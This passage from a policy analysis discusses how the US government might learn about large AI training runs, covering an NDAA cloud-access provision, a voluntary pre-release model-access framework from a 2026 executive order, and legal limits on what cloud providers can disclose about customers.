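Congress has used defense legislation to limit cloud access before. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, section 1692 of that bill prohibits citizens of certain foreign countries from accessing the Pentagon's cloud resources. The provision protects the government's own systems but gives officials no information about anyone else's training runs.

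### The voluntary framework for new models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which AI developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement needed no new statute because companies may choose to share their own products with officials.

The framework is still unpublished, and *The Information* reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about it, so outsiders cannot tell what the government tests or whether developers also disclose how they trained the models. It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice, because developers have seen Commerce force Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter.

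Early access to a finished model is a poor substitute for a report on training. The training run is usually over by the time officials receive the model, and a developer that trains a model for internal use may never plan to release it. The government could ask developers to add advance notice of large training runs to the framework. The SCA would not prohibit this, because each developer would be describing its own activity.

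Cloud providers have less freedom to volunteer information. Without their customers' consent, they can give totals to the government, such as the number of chips in a data center or the share in use, if the figures do not reveal what a particular customer is doing. Totals for a cluster with only one tenant would reveal that, and the largest training runs are the most likely to be alone on a cluster.
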